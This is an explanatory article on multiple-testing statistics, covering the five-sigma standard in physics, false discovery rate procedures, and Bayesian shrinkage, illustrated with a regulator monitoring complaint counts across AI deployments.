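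Staley, a philosopher, replies that ATLAS used the p-value only to convince a large and varied audience that a background fluctuation was not a reasonable explanation. The case that the particle was real also rested on other evidence, such as the agreement between different types of decay. Staley thinks the choice of five sigma reflects the harm a false announcement would do and the value of a correct one for further research. This is a good answer to the charge that significance tests are bad science, but a weaker defence of the number five, because the harms and benefits differ from one search to the next.

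O'Hagan's message also raised the worry that with enough data even a tiny p-value might mean little, and an example from Lyons supports it. Suppose a background-only theory predicts 1 event and a rival theory with a new particle predicts 10. Physicists observe 10, a 5.2-sigma excess that exactly matches the rival's prediction. They then run the experiment ten times as long, so the predictions become 10 and 100, and observe 31. The excess over the background is 5.3 sigma, but the data are now about 100 million times more probable under the background-only theory than under the rival. Neither theory fits 31 events well, so the sensible conclusion is that something else is going on, perhaps a weaker signal or a misjudged background. Both results pass the five-sigma bar despite this difference, and Lyons says there is no obvious way to make the bar rise as data accumulate.

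### Different bars for different searches

Lyons and Dorigo both call it illogical to penalise one experiment for the number of places that other experiments search. Some experiments measure a single quantity, such as the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. They have no look-elsewhere effect, yet they face the same bar as a search through hundreds of histograms. Similarly, suppose an inspector at the regulator received a tip-off about the insurer's assistant and checked only its complaint count. Under a five-sigma rule, the inspector would have to wait for 270 complaints in a month, the same number as without the tip-off.

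In 2013 Lyons proposed a separate threshold for each kind of search, based on how surprising the discovery would be, how much it would matter, how many places the search covers and how large the systematic errors might be. Dorigo adjusted the list to his own taste. The table gives nine of his 15 searches, with his ratings.

| Search | Surprise | Places searched | Systematic errors | Dorigo's threshold | Lyons's threshold |
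|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single top quark | None | None | Low | 3 | 3 |
| Neutrinos changing type | Medium | Medium | Low | 4 | 4 |
| Higgs boson | Medium | Medium | Medium | 5 | 5 |
| Magnetism of the muon | High | None | High | 5 | 4 |
| Dark energy | High | Medium | High | 6 | 5 |
| 750 GeV particle | High | High | Low | 6 | Not rated |
| Supersymmetry (partners for all known particles) | High | Very high | Medium | 7 | 7 |
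| Gravitational waves | Low | Huge | High | 7 | 7 |
| Faster-than-light neutrinos | Huge | None | Very high | No figure | Above 8 |

The two men differ on three of the 14 searches they both rated, each time by one sigma. One sigma can be a large gap, since the p-value at four sigma is 110 times the p-value at five. Both offered the numbers to start a discussion. A real scheme would need a committee to settle the ratings before each search began, and Lyons has suggested that a group of respected physicists might decide which results count as discoveries. In *Extraordinary claims*, Dorigo (2015) calls the present standard an "ad-hoc recipe with no solid foundations", but in a seminar the following year he allowed that a convention can be useful as long as people remember the reasons for it.

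Grosso and colleagues, who include Lyons, propose a simpler scheme in which a claim of new physics would need five sigma globally, after correction for the places that the analysis searched. Confirming something that the Standard Model predicts would take 3.5 sigma. Very broad searches for anything unusual would flag whatever passed three sigma globally, and a separate analysis of new data would then have to meet the full standard. The standard for new physics would be stricter than it is now. For example, CMS's trial factor for the Higgs boson was about 12, so five sigma globally would have required about 5.5 sigma locally. Grosso and colleagues keep the five-sigma threshold because nobody can calculate a correction for all the other searches in the field, a problem that is no smaller now than in Rosenfeld's day.

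### The standard in 2026

Physicists still follow the five-sigma convention, even for results that theory predicts. On 3 November 2026, CERN's *LHCb finds evidence of one-in-ten-billion particle decay* reported that the LHCb experiment had found a very rare decay of a particle containing a beauty quark, at about the rate that the Standard Model predicts. The significance is 3.2 sigma, so the team calls it "evidence" and will keep collecting data until it reaches five. There is some reason for patience even with a predicted decay, because LHCb and CMS together claimed evidence for this one in 2015 and later data did not support the claim.

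Experiments now commonly report global as well as local significance. ATLAS's *Search for electroweak scale dijet resonances in pile-up collisions* (2026) reports its largest excess, at 112 GeV, as 3.0 sigma locally and 2.3 sigma globally.

Dorigo ended his 2016 seminar by telling the audience to expect a spurious five-sigma effect from the LHC soon. In May 2026, Chekanov and Weik wrote that neither ATLAS nor CMS had seen an unexplained local excess of even 4.5 sigma. They find this suspicious because, by their simulations, an excess that large would be unremarkable in a search of only 28 distributions, and the experiments have looked at far more. Overlap between the searches may explain part of the shortfall, and so may the experiments' allowances for systematic errors, which lower the significance of every bump.

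The best-known unresolved excess is at about 95 GeV. *Indications for New Higgs Bosons* (Crivellin, Ashanujjaman and colleagues, 2026) lists local excesses in photon pairs of 2.9 sigma at CMS and 1.7 sigma at ATLAS, and one of 2.3 sigma near 98 GeV from LEP, the LHC's predecessor. For these and weaker hints from other decays combined, it cites a global significance of 3.4 sigma, or about one chance in 3,000. The 750 GeV fluke had reached about 2.9 sigma after a similar combination. The 95 GeV figure is probably somewhat too high, because physicists chose which results to combine after seeing where the bumps were.

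Crivellin and colleagues also argue for a second new particle, at 152 GeV, and cite an analysis that puts it above five sigma. Their own analysis, which assumes a specific theory, gives about four. The five-sigma figure comes from theorists who combined the experiments' published data under a simplified model, and ATLAS and CMS have not announced a discovery. A result above five sigma is evidently not enough when it does not come from the experiments themselves. Crivellin and colleagues expect that data from the LHC's third run could confirm both particles.

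## Accepting a known share of false leads: the false discovery rate

A physicist who announces a new particle is telling colleagues that a question is settled, so a single false announcement does real damage. A false alarm does less harm to the regulator, which loses only the few days somebody spent checking an AI deployment. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) argue in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* that in searches like the regulator's, the harm from false alarms depends on how many real findings come with them. For example, five false leads are a serious problem on a list of six but only a nuisance on a list of 100.

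Benjamini and Hochberg accept family-wise control in some settings. If several new drugs are compared with a standard one and doctors will adopt whichever does significantly better, one false result can put the wrong drug into use. But a company that screens thousands of chemicals for possible drugs will test the promising ones again anyway, so it wants as many candidates as possible, as long as false leads don't take up too much of the second round. Benjamini and Hochberg were also responding to surveys of medical journals, which had found that researchers often made no correction at all. Benjamini and Hochberg blamed this partly on how many real effects the strict corrections miss.

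### The procedure

The regulator first chooses q, the highest false discovery rate it will accept. Statisticians have not agreed on a standard value, but according to Bradley Efron's textbook chapter *False Discovery Rate Control*, 10% is popular. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then has four steps:

1. Run all m tests and sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the i-th smallest p-value with i × q/m.
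3. Find the largest i whose p-value is at or below its threshold.
4. Raise an alarm for that p-value and for every smaller one.

Benjamini and Hochberg demonstrate it on a trial in 421 heart-attack patients, which compared a new dosing schedule for one clot-dissolving drug with the standard use of another. The trial's researchers compared 15 kinds of event after treatment, including death, bleeding and allergic reactions. They made no correction and concluded that the new schedule substantially reduced deaths in hospital. The table compares the 15 p-values with the cutoffs from both corrections at the 5% level.

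| Rank i | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0033 | 0.0067 |
| 3 | 0.0019 | 0.0033 | 0.0100 |
| 4 (deaths) | 0.0095 | 0.0033 | 0.0133 |
| 5 | 0.0201 | 0.0033 | 0.0167 |
| 6 | 0.0278 | 0.0033 | 0.0200 |
| 7 | 0.0298 | 0.0033 | 0.0233 |
| 8 | 0.0344 | 0.0033 | 0.0267 |
| 9 | 0.0459 | 0.0033 | 0.0300 |
| 10 to 15 | 0.3240 to 1.0000 | 0.0033 | 0.0333 to 0.0500 |

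Without a correction, nine results are significant. Bonferroni keeps three, one for allergic reactions and two for bleeding. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps those three and the reduction in deaths.

Step 4 can raise an alarm for a p-value that is above its own threshold. At q = 6.5%, the sixth p-value is above its threshold of 0.0260, but the eighth just meets its threshold of 0.0347, so the procedure raises alarms for all of the first eight.

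The thresholds come from an estimate of the share of alarms that are false. If the regulator raises an alarm for every p-value at or below a threshold t, it should expect at most m × t false alarms. Dividing m × t by the number of alarms raised gives a cautious estimate of the false share. Benjamini and Hochberg prove that their procedure picks the threshold that produces the most alarms while keeping this estimate at or below q. Suppose the regulator sets q at 10% and the procedure stops at 50 alarms. The threshold is then 50 × 0.1/100,000, or 5 in 100,000, at which chance alone would produce at most five alarms on average.

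The same estimate explains why the procedure doesn't require the number of real effects. Ioannidis's formula for the share of alarms that are real requires both that number and the sensitivity. The procedure instead uses the number of alarms, which grows with both. At the 5% threshold in his gene scan, chance alone would account for nearly all the alarms, so the procedure would use a far stricter threshold.

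The textbook chapter *Large-Scale Hypothesis Testing and False-Discovery Rates* applies the procedure to the activity of 6,033 genes in 52 men with prostate cancer and 50 without. At q = 10%, it picks out 28 genes that are more active in the patients, of which about three should be flukes. A slightly improved version of Bonferroni finds seven.

The chapter also raises the fair objection that the verdict on one gene depends on the results for all the others. At q = 10%, the insurer's assistant would need about 267 complaints to trigger the month's only alarm, which is also the Bonferroni threshold at 10%, but only about 255 if it were one of 50 alarms. This dependence makes sense if the cells are alike, because many alarms elsewhere are then evidence that real problems are common this month. It makes less sense if the other alarms come from deployments that have little to do with insurance.

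The procedure is older than the 1995 paper. *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) traces it to a suggestion by Eklund in the 1960s, and R. J. Simes suggested it again in 1986. Other statisticians showed that it does not control the family-wise error rate, which at the time was a good reason not to use it. Benjamini and Hochberg defined a different error rate, the false discovery rate, and proved that the procedure controls it.

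### Why the false discovery rate is (m₀/m)·q

If m₀ of the m null hypotheses are true and the tests are independent, the FDR is at most (m₀/m)·q. Benjamini and Hochberg proved this by induction, and *On the Benjamini-Hochberg Method* (Ferreira and Zwinderman, 2006) gives a shorter proof. The version here assumes that the p-value of a true null hypothesis is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it is at or below t with probability t.

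Let A be the number of alarms. The false share of the list is a sum with one term for each cell whose null hypothesis is true, and that term is 1/A if the cell is on the list and 0 if it is not. For any such cell j, let Aⱼ be the number of alarms the procedure would raise if that cell's p-value were replaced with zero and the others were unchanged. Aⱼ depends only on the other cells, and it is at least 1 because a p-value of zero always passes.

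Cell j is on the real list exactly when its real p-value is at or below Aⱼ × q/m. In that case the real list also has Aⱼ alarms, because lowering a p-value that has already passed changes nothing. Since cell j is independent of the others, the probability that it passes is Aⱼ × q/m, and if it passes, it adds 1/Aⱼ to the false share. Its average contribution is therefore

(Aⱼ × q/m) × (1/Aⱼ) = q/m

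Adding up the m₀ true null hypotheses gives (m₀/m)·q.

Aⱼ cancels because the thresholds rise in proportion to i. Benjamini and Yekutieli show that if the thresholds rose faster or more slowly, the FDR would depend on how strong the real effects are. With the Benjamini–Hochberg thresholds, the FDR doesn't depend on the strength of the real effects or on how those effects depend on one another. If 1,000 of the regulator's 100,000 cells have a real problem and the cells are independent, setting q at 10% gives an FDR of exactly 9.9%, whether the problems are large or small.

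### When nothing is real

In an ordinary month, when nothing has gone wrong, every alarm is false. The false share is then 1 if there are any alarms and 0 if there are none, so its average (the FDR) equals the probability of at least one false alarm (the family-wise error rate). If the cells are independent, a regulator that sets q at 10% will have an empty list in nine ordinary months out of ten. *Testing Multiple Hypotheses* (2015), a set of lecture notes from MIT, proves that the average number of false alarms in an ordinary month is then below about 0.2.

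The FDR and the family-wise error rate differ once some effects are real. The FDR averages the false share of each list, which is never more than 1 and is often much less, while the family-wise error rate counts any list with a false alarm as 1. The FDR is therefore at most the family-wise error rate, so Bonferroni controls both, while the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls only the FDR. In a month when Benjamini–Hochberg catches 90 real problems at q = 10%, it will typically add about ten false alarms, and a list with none would be very unusual.

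### What the guarantee leaves out

The FDR is an average over many repetitions of the search, so the false share of any one list may be much higher. Benjamini and Hochberg explain that no procedure that ever raises an alarm can keep the false share of every list below q, because if nothing is real, even a list with a single alarm is 100% false.

The average also includes the empty lists, which count as zero. If the FDR is 10% but half the lists are empty, the other half average 20% false alarms. Storey (2002), in *A direct approach to false discovery rates*, considers this misleading and prefers the average false share among lists with at least one alarm, which he calls the positive false discovery rate. But this rate is always 100% when there are no real anomalies, so no procedure can guarantee that it stays low, and it can only be estimated.

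Correlation between tests makes the false share of any one list less predictable. Efron's chapter describes 1,000 simulated searches of 3,000 independent tests, of which 150 had a real effect averaging 2.5 sigma. With q at 10%, the false share averaged 9.5%, with a standard deviation of 3.8 percentage points. In 1,000 more searches with modest correlations among the tests, the average fell to 7.5%, but the standard deviation rose to 6.4 points, with more lists either almost entirely right or badly wrong. Ferreira and Zwinderman prove that with independent tests and a great many alarms, the actual false share settles very close to (m₀/m)·q.

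The MIT notes give an extreme case. Suppose the regulator runs one test 50 times under different names, and nothing is wrong. At q = 10%, all 50 copies raise an alarm together in one month out of ten, and none does in the other nine. The FDR is exactly 10%, yet every list of alarms the regulator sees contains only false leads.

The guarantee also provides little information about the weakest alarm on a list. The FDR is the chance that an alarm drawn at random from the list is false, and the alarm with the largest p-value is more likely to be false than most. In *The edge of discovery*, Soloff, Xiang and Fithian (2022) reran Benjamini and Hochberg's original simulations and found settings in which, at q = 5%, the weakest alarm was false more than 30% of the time. In a simulation with 64 tests, a quarter of them with real effects, and q = 20%, the weakest alarm was more likely to be false than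 real.

Soloff and colleagues propose a different stopping point. Their procedure keeps the k smallest p-values, where k is the number that minimises

(k-th smallest p-value) − ℓ × k/m

and ℓ is a level that the analyst chooses. In effect, the list grows only as long as the p-values rise by less than ℓ/m, on balance, for each extra alarm. If the tests are independent and small p-values are the likeliest ones for real effects, the chance that the last alarm is false is ℓ times the proportion of true null hypotheses. On the heart-attack trial with ℓ = 5%, this procedure stops after three results. The fourth p-value is 0.0076 above the third, more than twice the 0.0033 that ℓ/m allows, so the reduction in deaths drops out again. At ℓ = 10%, the procedure keeps eight results, deaths included, so the answer for a list this short depends heavily on the level.

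They also show how to choose an FDR level by weighing the loss from a false lead against the gain from a real one. If the loss is ω times the gain, an alarm is worth following up when its chance of being false is below 1/(1 + ω). Suppose a regulator loses a quarter as much by checking a false alarm as it gains by catching a real problem. Then any alarm with less than an 80% chance of being false is worth checking, and a list with an FDR of 10% would leave out many of these. But an analyst whose break-even point is 10% gains nothing overall from a list that is 10% false, because the losses from the false leads cancel the gains from the real ones.

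### Estimating the share of true null hypotheses

Since the FDR is (m₀/m)·q, the procedure is stricter than it needs to be when many effects are real. If half the null hypotheses were false, the regulator could run it at 20% and still have an FDR of 10%. Storey estimates m₀/m from the data. The p-values of true null hypotheses spread evenly between 0 and 1, while those of real effects crowd towards zero, so nearly all the large p-values should come from true nulls. Storey counts the p-values above some cutoff λ, such as 0.5, and scales the count up:

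estimated m₀/m = (number of p-values above λ) / ((1 − λ) × m)

The analyst then runs the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at q divided by this estimate.

In the heart-attack trial, four of the 15 p-values are above 0.5, whereas 15 true null hypotheses would produce 7.5 on average. The estimated share of true nulls is therefore 4/7.5, or 53%. This lets the procedure run at 9.4% instead of 5%, and all nine results that were significant without correction pass. An estimate based on four p-values is not very reliable, and Storey designed the method for much larger sets of independent tests. In his simulations of 1,000 tests, the largest gain in sensitivity was more than eightfold, in a case where nine effects in ten were real. If only 1% of the cells in the regulator's watch over AI deployments have a real problem, the correction raises the working level only from 10% to about 10.1%.

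Storey also suggests fixing the threshold and estimating the false share, which is more useful here than fixing q and letting the data set the threshold. A three-sigma threshold produces about 135 false alarms a month from the regulator's table. If 300 alarms come up, roughly 45% are false, and if 140 come up, nearly all are. The staff can see roughly how good the list is before they decide how much time to spend on it. Storey also defines a "q-value" for each result as the lowest positive false discovery rate of any list that would include it.

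These estimates become less reliable when the tests are correlated. If a shared fluke pushes up thousands of cells at once, fewer p-values lie above 0.5 and the estimated share of true nulls falls. The procedure then relaxes its threshold in a month when it should be stricter.

### Tests that depend on one another

The proof assumed independent tests, and the regulator's cells are not independent. Benjamini and Yekutieli prove that the FDR still stays at or below (m₀/m)·q under a form of positive dependence. A higher result in a true null cell must not lower the probability of any event that raising test results can cause but never undo, such as "at least ten other cells are above three sigma". For one-sided tests on normally distributed data, this condition holds if no true null cell is negatively correlated with any other cell.

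Many of the regulator's measures, such as complaints and requests for a human agent, probably meet this condition. It fails for measures of mutually exclusive outcomes, such as a conversation ending in a transfer or with the customer giving up, because a month with unusually many transfers will tend to have fewer customers who give up.

For tests with any kind of dependence, Benjamini and Yekutieli offer a stricter version, which replaces q with

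q / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m)

The proof again starts from the amount one true null cell adds to the false share. The range of p-values from 0 to q is divided into m steps of width q/m. If the cell's p-value falls in the j-th step, the cell can be on the list only if the list has at least j alarms, so it adds at most 1/j. The p-value falls in each step with probability q/m, however the cells are related. The average contribution is therefore at most q/m × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m), and dividing q by the sum in advance cancels that extra factor.

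For 15 tests the sum is 3.3, and the stricter version no longer finds a significant reduction in deaths in the heart-attack trial. For 100,000 tests the sum is about 12. With 50 alarms and q at 10%, the insurer's assistant would then need about 263 complaints instead of 255. At the same level, the procedure is stricter than Bonferroni until the list reaches 13 alarms. Bonferroni also works under any dependence, so a regulator that expects only a handful of real problems a month would do better to use Bonferroni.

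Benjamini and Yekutieli call their own correction "very often unneeded", and *Revisiting dependence in multiple testing* (2026) describes it as often too conservative in practice. *Bringing closure to FDR control* (2025) and *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) construct a refined version with the same guarantee that raises every alarm the original raises and sometimes more.

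Until this year, many statisticians expected the plain procedure to be safe for two-sided tests on normal data, whatever the correlations. Benjamini wrote in 2010 that simulations and theory together gave "convincing" evidence of this. In July, *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) gave a counterexample in which the FDR is above 1.04% at q = 1%. *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* (Lei, 2026) then gave worse cases. At q = 10%, the FDR can approach 12.1% for two-sided tests and 15.2% for one-sided tests. At q = 1%, the figures are 1.36% and 1.83%. The ratio of the FDR to q can grow without limit as q shrinks, though very slowly.

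In Lei's one-sided example, a common influence moves all the true null cells in one direction and the cells with real effects in the other. When it pushes the null cells up, more false alarms enter the list and real effects drop off it. Lei built the example to make the procedure fail, and a real table of outcome measures is unlikely to resemble it. But nobody has proved that it is the worst possible case. Lei conjectures that it is close to the worst when q is small, and reports that neither he nor the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol could disprove the conjecture.

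For the regulator's 100,000 cells, the only guarantee that holds under any dependence is that the FDR is at most about 12 times q. At q = 10%, that limit is above 100%, so it doesn't constrain the FDR.

Some recent methods require partial knowledge of how the tests are related. *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure* (2026) bounds the false discovery rate for normally distributed data whose correlations die away, and the bound does not grow with the number of tests. *Controlling the false discovery rate under a non-parametric graphical dependence model* (2025) calls the assumption of arbitrary dependence "overly pessimistic for most applications". In its method, the analyst draws a graph linking tests that may affect each other. If the graph has no links, the method is the ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The regulator could link the 50 measures of each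 deployment and treat different deployments as independent, although a public holiday that changed customers' behaviour everywhere would break that assumption.

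## Reporting without correction, or shrinking the estimates

Bonferroni, the five-sigma standard and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure are ways of deciding how strict a threshold should be. Some epidemiologists don't consider a wide search a reason to tighten the threshold, and many Bayesian statisticians prefer to adjust the estimates instead.

### Rothman's argument

Researchers who decline to correct often cite *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (Rothman, 1990), by the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman. In his view, a correction makes sense only to someone who takes chance as the first explanation for whatever turns up in the data, whereas empirical science presumes that nature follows regular laws which observation can uncover. He also argues that correction reduces false alarms but increases misses. Rothman concludes that researchers who study real observations rather than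 random numbers will make fewer errors of interpretation if they don't correct. He adds that they shouldn't be so afraid of following a wrong lead that they miss an important one.

Savitz and Olshan (1995), in *Multiple Comparisons and Related Issues in the Interpretation of Epidemiologic Data*, argue that a finding's validity depends on the methods that produced it, not on when or how the investigators thought of the question, and that worrying about the question's origin distracts readers from real threats to validity. If the insurer's assistant receives 242 complaints in a month, an analyst who looks at nothing else has a three-sigma result, while a regulator who corrects for 100,000 cells has nothing to report, even though the customers had the same reasons to complain in both cases.

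Pawitan and Sjölander (2020) give a medical version of this puzzle in *Dealing with multiple testing*. A trial compares a cancer drug with a placebo on ten patient characteristics. The smallest p-value, 0.007, is for a score of how well patients can function, and the Bonferroni correction raises it to 0.07. If the researchers pass the data on that score alone to another group, the second group can apparently call the result significant. Pawitan and Sjölander trace the paradox to the use of p-values both to measure the evidence in one dataset and to describe how often a procedure would go wrong over many repetitions. That error rate depends on what else the researchers would have tested.

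The critics of correction were also closer to their opponents than the titles of their papers suggest. John Thompson (1998) replied to Savitz and Olshan in an invited commentary. In their answer, *Describing Data Requires No Adjustment for Multiple Comparisons* (1998), they agreed with him that researchers should seldom test hypotheses and should not use p-values when they do. They disagreed only over whether researchers who use p-values anyway should correct them, as Thompson thought they should.

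*Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem* (Frane, 2020) is much harsher. Frane points out that a correction doesn't assume that every null hypothesis is true. Even with only two true nulls, the chance of a false alarm is almost twice the nominal level. He also rejects the complaint that corrections miss real effects, because any test misses fewer effects if the analyst allows more false alarms. He says the proper remedy is a larger sample, or holding back the claim until a better study confirms it. He found nine papers that cited Rothman to justify uncorrected tests, all using the same sentence word for word.

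### Five thousand leads and fifty checks

Data can test Rothman's claim about real observations. The Ontario study of star signs used real hospital records, and nearly all the links its researchers rechecked disappeared. Real records contain plenty of chance variation, even if every hospital admission has a cause.

Geneticists once followed something close to Rothman's policy, testing favoured genes one at a time. Pawitan and Sjölander date this period from roughly the 1980s to the early 2000s. They accept that the strict genome-wide threshold misses many real links, but say that hardly anyone in the field now objects to it, because so much effort went into chasing false leads. They also note that fields with few leads to choose from usually do without formal correction.

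Like the geneticists, the regulator has far more leads than it can follow up, since its staff can check only 50 a month. Suppose that 100 of the 100,000 cells have a real problem, and that each problem raises the cell's result by four standard errors. (A standard error is the typical chance variation of a measurement, here 14 complaints for the insurer.) The uncorrected 5% threshold catches 99 of the 100 real problems, along with about 5,000 flukes. Staff who picked 50 alarms at random would find about one real problem.

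They would do far better to start with the largest results. All but two or three of the top 50 would be real problems. But checking only the top 50 amounts to setting a threshold of about four sigma, which is itself a correction. The ranking also doesn't show when to stop. In an ordinary month, all of the top 50 would be flukes, and the staff would still check every one.

Rothman's advice to follow leads assumes that missing a lead does much more harm than following one. Greenland and Hofman (2019), in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*, argue that the dispute over correction is mainly about such assumptions. They accept uncorrected results when a study asks one focused question, tests a few closely related hypotheses and reports them all with equal emphasis. They call the same policy "wildly impractical" for large-scale searches.

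Greenland and Hofman also criticize the Bonferroni correction. They argue that it makes sense only if real effects are very rare and false alarms do far more harm than misses, so much more that everyone affected can accept a sensitivity of a few percent for each test. Few users of the method state this assumption. Greenland and Hofman recommend asking who gains and who loses from each proposed rule. An AI company under investigation and a customer misled by its assistant would probably disagree about the regulator's threshold.

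Greenland and Hofman responded to Arvid Sjölander and Stijn Vansteelandt, who had recommended reporting uncorrected results and discussing the number of tests informally. In *Authors' reply to 'Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs'* (2019), Sjölander and Vansteelandt agree that costs matter to decisions but deny that they matter to belief. Their example is a study of whether a grandparent's food supply in childhood affects the grandchildren's health. One of its eight tests was significant, and eight true null hypotheses would produce at least one such result about a third of the time. They argue that whether it is rational to believe in the effect can't depend on the consequences of announcing it.

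This distinction is sound. The regulator can use costs to decide how likely a problem must be before someone investigates, but it still needs to know how likely the problem is, and a p-value alone doesn't provide that. The results from the other cells can help, and Greenland, Hofman, Sjölander and Vansteelandt all support sharing information between tests.

### Pulling estimates towards the average

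Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2012), in *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons*, doubt that the null hypothesis is ever exactly true in social science, since two school programmes, for example, never have precisely the same effect. They worry more about claims that get the direction of an effect wrong (Type S, or sign, errors) or greatly exaggerate its size (Type M, or magnitude, errors). The largest of many noisy estimates is usually an exaggeration, so they fit one multilevel, or hierarchical, model to all the estimates, which pulls each of them towards the group average. This is called shrinkage or partial pooling.

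The simplest version assumes that the true effects follow a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and that each measurement y adds chance error with standard deviation σ. The best estimate of one true effect is then

μ + (y − μ) × τ²/(τ² + σ²)

The fraction is the shrinkage factor. If the true effects vary a lot compared with the error, it is close to 1 and the estimate stays close to the measurement. If they vary little, most of the differences between the measurements must be noise, and the estimate moves nearly all the way to the average. With μ = 0, τ = 0.5 and σ = 1, the factor is 0.25/1.25, or 0.2, so an observed shift of 4 shrinks to 0.8. For the insurer's assistant, an estimate of 56 extra complaints would shrink to about 11.

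The uncertainty also shrinks, but proportionally less than the estimate. In this example the standard deviation of the estimate falls from 1 to 0.45, so the 95% interval around 0.8 still includes zero. An observed shift has to reach about 4.5 before its interval excludes zero. This threshold follows from how little the true effects vary, not from a choice by the analyst.

A classic dataset covers coaching for a college entrance test at eight schools. The largest estimated gain was 28 points, with a standard error of 15, and the multilevel model shrinks it to 11. Gelman and colleagues simulated 1,000 such studies in which the true gains had a standard deviation of 5 points. With uncorrected tests, 47% of the studies contained at least one significant difference between two schools, and only 63% of the significant differences were in the right direction. With the multilevel model, 5% of the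 studies contained a significant difference, and 89% of those differences were in the right direction.

Gelman ran a larger version in the blog post *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem* (Gelman, 2016), with a million comparisons and the same values of τ and σ as above.

| A million comparisons, τ = 0.5, σ = 1 | Uncorrected | Multilevel |
|---|---|---|
| 95% intervals that exclude zero | 73,774 | 62 |
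| Average size of those estimates | 2.45 | 0.95 |
| Average size of the true effects | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| Wrong direction | 13.9% | 3.2% |

The uncorrected estimates were more than four times too large on average. The multilevel estimates were about right, even though they were the 62 most extreme of a million.

A multilevel model can also be less strict than a correction. The US education statistics agency compares the average mathematics scores of every pair of states and controls the false discovery rate. Gelman and colleagues found that the model could rank more pairs with confidence, because the real differences between states are large and there is little noise.

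All this depends on the model, and Gelman acknowledges that the results will in general be off if the true effects don't follow the assumed curve. With many comparisons, the analyst can estimate τ from the data, but still has to decide which estimates to pull towards which average. Gelman and colleagues consider a study with five outcomes, three treatments, two sexes and four racial groups, and say that nobody should treat the 120 combinations as interchangeable. The regulator could reasonably pool the complaint rates of similar deployments, but pooling complaint rates with refusals would be harder to justify.

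A model also can't account for comparisons left out of it. Gelman later wrote a paper with Eric Loken about how multiple comparisons can mislead researchers who weren't fishing for results. *Gelman recognizes his error-statistical (Bayesian) foundations* (2014) quotes him as calling it one of life's "horrible ironies" that he wrote the 2012 paper and "now I spend lots of time worrying about multiple comparisons".

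### When a few effects are large

A more serious objection for the regulator is that a normal curve does not allow for rare, large effects. In the example with 100 real problems, the true shift is zero in 999 cells out of 1,000 and four standard errors in the other one. The variance of the true shifts is about 0.016, so the shrinkage factor is 0.016/1.016, or 1.6%. An observed shift of four standard errors shrinks to 0.06. The interval for the insurer's assistant would exclude zero only if the observed shift reached about 16 standard errors, or more than 420 complaints in a month instead of the usual 200, so the model would miss all 100 problems.

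The fault lies in the assumed curve and not in the idea of sharing information between cells. Efron (2008), in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, suggests a different assumption for searches like this. Each case belongs to one of two groups, null or real. A share p₀ of the cases are null, and their results z, measured in sigma, follow a curve f₀(z). The remaining share, p₁, are real and follow a curve f₁(z). Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a case with result z is null:

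fdr(z) = p₀f₀(z) / [p₀f₀(z) + p₁f₁(z)]

Efron calls this the local false discovery rate, which describes a single alarm of a given size rather than a whole list of alarms, as the ordinary false discovery rate does.

In the regulator's table, p₁ is 1 in 1,000, null results follow a normal curve around 0, and real ones follow a normal curve around 4. A result z is therefore e^(4z − 8) times as probable in a cell with a real problem as in a null one. This ratio is 55 at three sigma, about 3,000 at four and about 163,000 at five. Multiplying it by the initial odds of 1 to 999 gives the odds that the cell has a real problem. The probability of a real problem is then about 5% at three sigma, 75% at four and 99% at five.

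Under the two-group model, the average estimate for a four-sigma result is about 3 standard errors, or 75% of the observed value, compared with 0.06 under the normal curve. A three-sigma result shrinks to 0.2. The model leaves large effects nearly unchanged and removes most of the small ones, which is what a search for rare problems needs.

About 53 cells in the table would exceed four sigma, and about three of them, or 6%, would be flukes. But a cell exactly at four sigma has a 25% chance of being a fluke.

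Gelman and colleagues accept that effects of exactly zero can make sense in genetics, where a treatment may leave most genes untouched. Efron thinks a single normal curve could reasonably describe a comparison of 3,748 California high schools, which all differ to some degree. Monitoring AI deployments probably resembles the genetic case more closely, at least for problems such as a faulty software update, which affects some deployments and leaves the rest unchanged.

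### The share of real effects

The probabilities depend heavily on how common real problems are. The table keeps the shift at four standard errors and changes only the share of cells that have a real shift.

| Share of cells with a real problem | Real at 3 sigma | Real at 4 sigma | Real at 5 sigma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 36% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 75% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 23% | 94% |
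| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05% | 3% | 62% |

A four-sigma alarm is almost certainly real in the top row and almost certainly a fluke in the bottom row. Efron reports a gene only if its local false discovery rate is 20% or less, because following up much weaker candidates wastes researchers' resources. Under that rule, the insurer's assistant would raise an alarm at 249 complaints if one cell in 100 had a real problem, and at 257 if one in 1,000 did. Each further tenfold drop in the share of cells with real problems raises the threshold by about eight complaints.

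The chance that an alarm is real also depends on the size of the real effects. If the problems raised results by only two standard errors, a four-sigma alarm would be real 29% of the time instead of 75%.

Efron avoids guessing either figure by estimating the denominator of the fraction from the data. The denominator is the curve that all the results follow together, and with thousands of cases an analyst can read it off a histogram. In the prostate cancer data, 17 of the 6,033 genes have results between 3.1 and 3.3 sigma, where chance would put about 2.7, so roughly 2.7/17, or 16%, of them are flukes. A smooth curve fitted to the whole histogram gives 24%, so a single bar is only a rough guide. The regulator would see about 11 cells between 3.9 and 4.1 sigma, where chance would put about three, and could conclude that roughly a quarter of them are flukes without knowing how many real problems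 there are. All these figures assume that the theoretical curve for null cases is right. Efron often replaces it with an empirical null, a spread of chance results estimated from the data.

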